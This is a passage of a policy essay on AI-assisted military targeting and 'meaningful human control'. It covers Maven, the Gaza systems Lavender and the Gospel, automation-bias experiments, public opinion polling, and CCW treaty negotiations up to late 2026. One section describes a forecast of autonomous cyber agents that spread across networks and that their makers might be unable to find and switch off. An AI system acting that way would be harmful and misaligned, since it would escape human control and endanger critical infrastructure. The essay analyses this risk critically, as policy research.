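Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that Maven had helped find targets for more than 85 American air strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of the US command for the Middle East, said that people checked the software's suggestions. In another Bloomberg report that month, a targeting officer estimated that he could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That would reduce the average time for each target from two minutes to 45 seconds.

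Less time is not necessarily worse, because the software may have saved the officer from looking up coordinates. But Bloomberg also reported that soldiers correctly identified tanks 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, and less than 30 per cent for Maven in snow. If those figures are typical, the software speeds up the more accurate part of the process, which is the person's check. An army could correct this by giving officers more time, so the Maven figures alone do not show that the original standard is inadequate. They come from one officer's estimate and one unit's experience, and are weak evidence about later versions.

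In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) distinguish programs that process intelligence from programs that recommend targets, and argue that a criticism of one kind may not apply to the other. Finding a vehicle in a satellite image, for example, is a different task from judging whether a man belongs to an armed group. Wood and colleagues also warn that journalists often uncritically repeat the marketing of Palantir, the company that makes the Maven Smart System.

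### The systems reported in Gaza

Most of what the public knows about software that recommends people as targets comes from the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. Investigations by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on accounts from unnamed intelligence officers, described three tools. Lavender rates people by how likely they are to be militants, the Gospel lists buildings as targets, and Where's Daddy? alerts operators when a marked person enters a particular place, often the family home.

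Human Rights Watch (2024) checked these accounts against public statements, interviews, and a presentation and a book by Israeli officers. It concluded that Lavender, or a tool using the same technology, learns from data on people the military already suspects. The algorithm finds what those people have in common and looks for similar people in the rest of the population. Possible signs include belonging to a chat group with a suspect, or repeatedly changing phones or addresses. Officers decide how high a score must be before someone counts as a target.

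War can produce some of these signs. People who flee their homes change addresses, and those who lose their phones get new ones. A program trained to detect these signs in peacetime could therefore flag more civilians as suspects when bombing displaces them. Human Rights Watch did not have access to Lavender and could not establish which signs it used.

The figures that people quote most often have different origins.

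| Figure | Source | Reply or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| As many as 37,000 people marked | Intelligence officers quoted by +972 and Local Call | The military says that Lavender is not a list of people it may attack |
| About 20 seconds to review a person | The same officers | The military says that analysts check targets independently |
| Errors in about 10 per cent of cases | The same officers | The result depends on who counts as a militant |
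| 3,600 targets hit in the first 100 hours | The Israeli Air Force | The figure does not show how many targets came from software |

The investigation, as quoted by Longreads (2024), says that officers in the first weeks often acted only as a "rubber stamp", using the 20 seconds mainly to make sure that the person was male. Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' claims. The military told The Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and UPI (2024) reported that military spokesman Nadav Shoshani also defended Lavender publicly. The military has been more open about the Gospel. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, quotes a statement that the system uses automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace".

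If the officers' figures are right, one person could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. An error rate of 10 per cent would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked. Checking only that each person is male would remove the women among them but leave nearly all the men, however carefully officers did it, because the check does not show whether a man is a fighter.

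In *Expedient or Reckless?*, the war crimes researcher Elliott (2024) tried to reconcile the two accounts by suggesting that the military was describing how it had designed the tools, while the officers were describing how people used them under pressure. He noted that the military did not expressly deny the 20-second reviews. He calculated from the air force's announcements that it had hit 36 targets an hour, and guessed that about ten military lawyers were available to review them at any time. He doubted that so few lawyers could review so many targets carefully.

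His own figures imply more time per target than this. If ten lawyers shared 36 targets an hour, a lawyer could spend nearly 17 minutes on each, about 50 times the reported 20 seconds. But the lawyers and the intelligence officers may have been doing different jobs, so both figures could be right. Cox, a former American military lawyer, objected in a comment on the article that a lawyer need not review every target, and that anonymous sources may be unreliable or biased. Elliott replied that many of the first week's targets had probably not been urgent, so the military could have taken longer over them.

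A 20-second review fails every version of meaningful human control that requires an informed judgement. To that extent, the reports from Gaza show only that an army did not apply the original standard. Officers could have examined the intelligence on each person, but the army reportedly did not require them to.

The decision about how many people to mark is the best support in the Gaza reports for the networked-AI objection. Elliott reports the officers' claim that Unit 8200, the Israeli signals intelligence unit, widened Lavender's search in the first weeks of the war. A person who makes such a change can add thousands of names in a moment without approving an attack on any of them. A rule about control over each attack would not cover that decision, though it probably affected more people than any single approval.

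The estimates of civilian harm raise a similar problem. The military divided Gaza into 620 blocks and tracked more than a million phones to see where people remained. Human Rights Watch found data for the same blocks that the military had apparently put online by mistake, including population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. It could not confirm how the military used the data. If officers relied on such figures to judge proportionality, a wrong figure for one block would have distorted every decision about that block, and even a careful officer might not have noticed the error.

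None of this means that the software decided for itself. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, Zach Campbell, a researcher at Human Rights Watch, called the ways the Israeli military used the tools "human decisions". The objection is compatible with Campbell's view, because it concerns decisions spread over many people. But outsiders cannot trace those decisions. The military did not answer the detailed questions Human Rights Watch sent it in May 2024.

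### Later uses, and disputes with the companies

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is thinner, even though such software is now more widely used. IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean policy institute, concluded that Israel was using AI to find more targets faster, not to choose them more carefully. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* had reached much the same view during the first year of the war. IEMed conceded that nobody outside the military could say exactly what the systems did, because the military had not given anyone access. Its conclusion is therefore based on results and testimony, not tests of the software.

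When the United States bombed Iran in 2026, its forces reportedly used AI to select targets and hit an unprecedented number in a short time. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) mention these reports in a study of public opinion and note that accounts of civilian casualties added to concern about the software. Such accounts do not establish whether the software caused the deaths. To find out, investigators would need to know which targets it proposed, what the reviewers saw, and whether the reviewers would have chosen the same targets without it.

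The companies that supply the software have some power over its use. Google helped develop Project Maven but decided not to renew the contract after thousands of its employees protested in 2018. It then promised not to develop AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in February 2025.

A more public dispute broke out in early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to remove restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In a February statement, he described intelligence analysis and operational planning as uses the company already supported.

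Anthropic thus drew its line in roughly the same place as the campaigners who wanted a ban on autonomous weapons. That line could allow a model that helped rank buildings for an officer to approve, as one would expect if the objection is right. The dispute also shows that a supplier can set conditions long before any attack, which few proposals for meaningful human control had considered. But a company can change its conditions, as Google did, and a government can buy from a competitor.

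### Whether people overrule the software

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how readily people defer to a machine. In two experiments, more than 500 participants briefly saw images, had to tell enemies from civilians, and then decided whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their minds. The robot disagreed at random, so its disagreement contained no information.

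When the robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their judgement in well over half of cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. They felt more confident when it agreed. Unlike Cummings's study of missile operators, the experiment concerned the decision to kill. But the participants were untrained students and members of the public, no lives were at stake, and the images were hard to remember. Soldiers who knew a system's record might trust it more or less than these participants did.

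In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were most inclined to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. A short introductory course could therefore make an officer worse at reviewing AI advice than no course, although the study compared people with different levels of knowledge and did not train anyone.

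Both experiments study individuals who receive advice, so they are relevant to the original standard. They do not test what happens when a recommendation passes through several people who each assume someone else has checked it.

### What the public objects to

Article 36's first premise was that people broadly reject machines that use force without human control. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch tested a similar claim in *Beyond Killer Robots*, a paper with the same title as the Copenhagen group's 2019 editorial. For the paper, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States.

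Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three were lethal and three were not, and within each group the uses ranged from support for human decisions to full autonomy. In every country, respondents gave the lowest ratings to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. But its average rating was below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain (3.89). People were more willing to accept AI that identifies targets for future air strikes.

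Respondents who thought AI was good for society were much more likely to support its military use. Those who favoured military force were also more likely to support it, but to a lesser extent. People who objected in principle to machines making decisions about life and death were no less supportive of the six uses overall. Their objection affected their support mainly for the fully autonomous lethal system.

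The public thus seems to draw the same line as the treaty proposals, between weapons that attack by themselves and software that helps people attack. This view gives governments little reason to regulate targeting software, but it does not show that the distinction is sound, because the question about air strikes did not specify how long anyone would spend checking the targets. Respondents who imagined a careful analyst might have answered differently if they had been told that each check would take 20 seconds. The survey also left out Israel, Ukraine and Russia, where people have more direct experience of these weapons.

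### Agents that attack computer networks

In all of these examples, the weapon is a missile or a bomb. Dubber and Lazar (2025) argued in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that autonomous software that attacks other computers could also cause a catastrophe. This software would find weaknesses in a network, break in and choose its next steps without waiting for instructions.

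The case for regarding these agents as more dangerous than physical weapons is that they have fewer physical limits. A drone needs a factory and fuel, has a limited range, and usually destroys itself when it strikes. A program can copy itself to thousands of computers in many countries using almost no resources. If it disabled electricity or water supplies, it could endanger far more people than a single drone strike, and its makers might be unable to find and switch off every copy. Rivalry between states also gives them a reason to deploy such agents before fully understanding them.

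Dubber and Lazar proposed political measures, defensive AI and backup systems that work without computers. The backup systems would help even if nobody knew who had launched the attack. But their argument is a forecast of a catastrophe, and nobody can yet say how likely the worst case is. An attacking program may fail on unfamiliar equipment, and engineers can often disconnect or repair what it has damaged.

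Cyber agents support the objection about scope, because delegates in Geneva deliberately concentrated on weapons that apply physical force. They are a weaker example of a decision spread over many people, because a commander who released an agent without knowing where it would go or how to stop it would clearly lack meaningful control under the original standard.

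## 2017 to 2026: human control in the treaty negotiations

The CCW's Fifth Review Conference set up the Group of Governmental Experts in December 2016, and the group first met in November 2017. Its subject was "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", so it kept the existing restriction to weapons. Many delegations already supported meaningful human control, but the group could adopt only what every delegation would accept.

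### The guiding principles of 2019

The group's first substantial result was a list of eleven guiding principles, which the parties to the convention endorsed in November 2019. One of them reads "Human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained", on the ground that people cannot transfer accountability to machines. The group had agreed ten of the principles in 2018 and added one in 2019. Under the added principle, human-machine interaction should ensure that any use of the weapons complies with international law. This interaction may take various forms and happen at various stages of a weapon's life, and how much is needed depends on the operational context and on the weapon system "as a whole".

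None of the eleven principles contains the words "meaningful human control". The United States and Israel had long preferred "appropriate human judgment", and under the consensus rule their resistance was enough to keep the phrase out. "Human-machine interaction" was easier to accept because it names a topic without setting a standard. The operator in Article 36's example, who presses a button whenever a light comes on, interacts with a machine but has no meaningful control over it. The principle on responsibility doesn't guarantee such control either, because a court can hold commanders responsible for strikes they had no real power to prevent.

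The wording has one advantage for people who think the debate is too narrow, because it covers the whole life of a weapon, not only the moment of firing. But a government can use the same breadth to argue that careful design makes up for little control during an attack, an argument Roff and Moyes had rejected. A chair's summary reproduced in Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* allows this argument, because people may exercise responsibility "in various ways across the life-cycle". It also includes a duty to ensure that an operator or commander exercises judgement over the operational context.

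Another principle is that states should not anthropomorphise the technology when they make policy. Van Rompaey published much the same complaint that year about diplomats who imagined the weapons as mechanical soldiers.

### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Many states came to support what diplomats call a "two-tier" approach. At the experts' meeting of 3 September 2026, the Swiss delegate described it as "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others" (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, transcript, 2026).

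The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a version of this that would add to existing law. The first part of this version includes bans on autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot anticipate and limit, and on all autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people partly because it believes they can hardly comply with the rule of distinction. It also warns that police forces might use such weapons, and that armed groups might acquire or misuse them.

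The second part would restrict the remaining weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object between launch and impact.

In September 2026, Russia's delegate told the committee preparing the Review Conference that existing law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that there were no convincing arguments for further limits, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The delegate called human control important for compliance with the law but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. Russia also expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm in war. The United States has likewise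 maintained that the law already governs every weapon. In a 2024 submission to the UN, it wrote that it had therefore considered a working definition unnecessary, but conceded that disagreement about the weapons' characteristics had led states to expect different outcomes.

The two camps disagree most clearly about weapons that accurately target soldiers. Existing law lets a commander use such a weapon if the attack meets the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, but the ICRC's ban would forbid it. Supporters of existing law can fairly say that the ban might rule out some lawful and even humane attacks. But a requirement of control excludes very little if states may choose their own forms of control. Austria's delegate warned the same committee of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

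The United States had raised a more practical difficulty with banning kinds of weapon. Its *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020) describes a missile that can recognise tanks. The Pentagon classes the missile as semi-autonomous if an operator picks out one tank and fires at it, and as autonomous if the operator fires it to loiter and find a tank on its own. A ban on the missile would therefore prohibit both uses. The ICRC's proposed wording avoids this problem by covering weapons "designed or used" to respond to people, so a prohibition can apply to a particular use of a weapon.

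By 2023 the group had agreed on some of the second part. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, and train operators adequately. The group had not agreed that any of this should become a treaty.

### The draft wording on judgement and control

In November 2023 the parties gave the group a new mandate to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The mandate left open whether the instrument would be binding. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, wrote a "rolling text" and revised it during 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

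In the 18 December 2025 version of its text, the last before the 2026 sessions, the GGE on LAWS provisionally agreed that "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the weapons' use and effects comply with international law. The phrase takes "control" from the campaigners and "judgement" and "appropriate" from the Pentagon. Three months earlier, delegates were still debating its meaning, as Varella reported in *Make It or Break It* (2025).

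Under the draft's purpose clause, control is a way of complying with existing law, not a separate requirement that a lawful weapon could fail. This settles, for the draft, a question that Horowitz and Scharre posed in 2015. Heyns's objection that a machine should not take a life even when it follows every rule therefore has little place in the draft, and could enter only through a clause on "due regard for ethical considerations".

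The draft lists measures by which states should ensure judgement and control.

| Subject | Measure in the December 2025 draft | What the draft leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Limit the types of target and restrict use to "military objects" | Whether a house that soldiers are using counts |
| Area | Limit the geographical scope and keep the weapon within a "defined perimeter" | How large the area may be |
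| Duration | Limit how long the operation lasts | Whether that means minutes or days |
| Engagements | Limit how many the weapon may carry out autonomously | How many |
| Intervention | Make timely deactivation possible "and/or" build in self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | Whether anyone can stop the weapon after launch |
| Changes to the mission | Prevent the weapon from significantly modifying its mission parameters without a person | Which changes are significant |

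These are largely the factors that Article 36 had identified in 2013 and 2016. But without figures, the limits exclude little. In the example of munitions searching for trucks, even the most dangerous search had a fixed area and duration. The word "or" weakens the measure on intervention, because a munition with no communications link could satisfy it by destroying itself when its fuel ran out.

The draft also differs from Article 36's standard in what people must control. A human must assess the legal obligations, but the draft does not require a new assessment for each attack. It limits "the scale of the operation", within which the weapon may carry out several engagements. Article 36 warned in 2016 that legal judgement might move from the individual attack to the whole operation, and the draft's wording allows that shift.

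Campaigners nevertheless saw much of their standard in the measures. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered that March, the Stop Killer Robots coalition welcomed the provisions on clear interfaces, instructions and training because they help users understand a system, "a key component of meaningful human control". It urged states to keep all such elements. In September 2025, 42 states had declared in a joint statement, read by Brazil, that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the number above 70.

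### What the group removed in 2026

The chair's draft of July 2026 no longer restricted the weapons to military objects. In its August working paper, the ICRC asked the group to restore the restriction, this time as "military objectives by nature", and to add the ban on targeting people. The ICRC still considered the draft a strong enough basis for negotiations, and listed parts that the group must keep, including requirements that the weapons be predictable and reliable.

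On 3 September, the second-to-last day of the final session, the chair presented another revision. He had removed a paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum for moving forward and warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package.

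More deletions followed. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the United States and Russia forced the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement that people review targets selected by AI. A Ukrainian summary of the same report, InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), adds that the words "predictable" and "reliable" were also cut, along with the duty to consider ethics. The changes took about 15 hours, with the cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. The Americans and Russians each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up.

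The Post relied on three unnamed people and on documents. Austria's public statement the following week supports the outline of its account. The Austrian delegate described deleted paragraphs and "partly fundamental changes" that a few unnamed delegations had made at the last minute. The American position is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's own rules, since the 2023 directive requires human judgement and contains provisions similar to those the Americans reportedly had removed. The Pentagon was revising that directive at the time and had not published the new version by late September.

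The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The chair and the Turkish delegate used the phrase "control and human judgment" when describing the result. Read literally, this requires the judgement to be human but not the control. The word order may be an accident of drafting, but it would suit a government that wanted an automatic cut-off to count as control, as Roff and Moyes had allowed for interventions.

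Turkey also put its interpretation on record. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said these references create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. The delegate added that a weapon may act autonomously within mission parameters a human has authorised beforehand. A state that takes this view can endorse the text without changing its practice, as Article 36 had feared would happen with a vague standard.

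Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

### Whether the text covers targeting software and networks

The December draft mentions neither decision-support systems nor networks. Under its definition, a combination of weapons and other components counts as an autonomous weapon if it can identify, select and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator". Software at a headquarters and a missile in the field might together form such a combination, particularly under the wording of September 2026, which requires only that the components operate together. But if an officer approves each target, a human has intervened and the combination falls outside the definition. The draft also includes a request that states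 reduce automation bias, but only for lethal autonomous weapon systems, so it does not cover an officer approving a list of targets in this way.

In November 2024, the provisional definition covered systems that "identify and/or select, and engage" a target (Congressional Research Service, 2025). This was broader than the later wording because a system did not have to both identify and select a target, but it still had to attack without a person intervening.

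The definition sets no minimum for what counts as intervening. If an officer approves a target after ten seconds, knowing only an address and a score, the system would probably fall outside the rules altogether. Human Rights Watch had tried to prevent this in 2012 by including weapons that operators barely supervise. Without such a clause, armed forces have a reason to add a nominal approver, since that would exempt a weapon from the conditions an autonomous weapon would have to meet.

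The text may leave out many strikes. According to InternetUA's summary, the Post also reported that American forces had used Anthropic's chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. If officers approved every strike on those targets, the text would cover none of the strikes, whatever the officers had checked.

One remark by in den Bosch, the chair, could bring the software back into the discussion. On the last day, the chair explained that a "specific group of targets" in the definition, such as one particular formation, is a group that the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined". If they set only a category, such as tanks, and the weapon decides which objects to attack, the weapon remains within the definition. This implies that firing at a group chosen by people may fall outside it. If software proposes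 20 vehicles, an officer approves the list and a swarm attacks them, whether the definition applies could depend on whether the officer "determined" the group or merely accepted it. However, the chair was not talking about target lists, and a state could easily argue that approval is enough.

States have dealt with the rest of military AI mainly in separate, non-binding documents. The American-led 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy applies to military AI in general. States that endorse it should train the people who use or approve such systems to understand their limits and resist automation bias. The Blueprint for Action, which governments endorsed at a summit in Seoul in 2024, also covers more than weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on AI in the military domain, and asked the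 Secretary-General to collect states' views, focusing specifically on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons.

That focus avoids duplicating the work in Geneva, but it splits a single chain of decisions between two sets of talks. The Geneva talks cover the missile if it chooses its own target, and the General Assembly's process covers the software that put a building on the target list. Neither had produced a binding rule about the officer who acts between those two steps. The declarations have the wider scope that critics wanted, but so far they require less of states than the draft on weapons, which at least lists limits on area, duration and targets.

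### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Three weeks earlier, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had proposed a mandate to negotiate a protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of the two years. A group of seven countries had wanted 25 days and a draft protocol in 2027. Political support seemed broad. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on 29 October, and he takes the vote as evidence of support for international controls on AI weapons.

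*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the negotiations over the mandate through the final night. Løvold favours a treaty, and much of his account comes from closed meetings. Russia had blocked the agenda on the first day, and the head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. By Thursday evening, every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday night, the states that wanted a treaty accepted "an instrument" in place of "protocol". At about two in the morning, the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

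The group of experts has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument by consensus. According to Jurist, the group is to recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and states will decide between them only after the drafting. The United States favoured voluntary norms at the conference. Russia raised procedural objections, repeated that existing law is sufficient, and cited a 2024 working paper in which it had argued for balancing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

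Jurist reports that Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states "supporting or open to negotiating" a binding instrument. The campaign's headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, is less precise, since a state that is open to negotiating has not promised to accept the result. Even so, 98 is a high number for a convention with 128 parties, though it did not affect the outcome. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push.

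Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The new mandate does go further than the 2023 one, because it covers the instrument itself and not only its elements. But any state can still block the text or its legal force, and the mandate no longer includes a commitment that the instrument will prohibit anything.

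The ICRC said it "regrets" that states had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and again asked for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control", a phrase it had also used in the title of a statement during the conference. Stop Killer Robots objected that the mandate would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Løvold thinks governments that are serious about rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere. States did this in 1997, when they negotiated a treaty on anti-personnel mines outside the consensus rule. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could include prohibitions that Russia and the United States reject, but it would not bind either country unless that country joined.

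On 24 November, three days after the conference ended, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric addressed the UN Security Council. According to the ICRC's (2026) title for the speech, no "weapon, technology or method of war" should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control. That wording would cover software that ranks buildings for an officer to approve, but the experts' mandate for 2027 and 2028 is still limited to lethal autonomous weapon systems.
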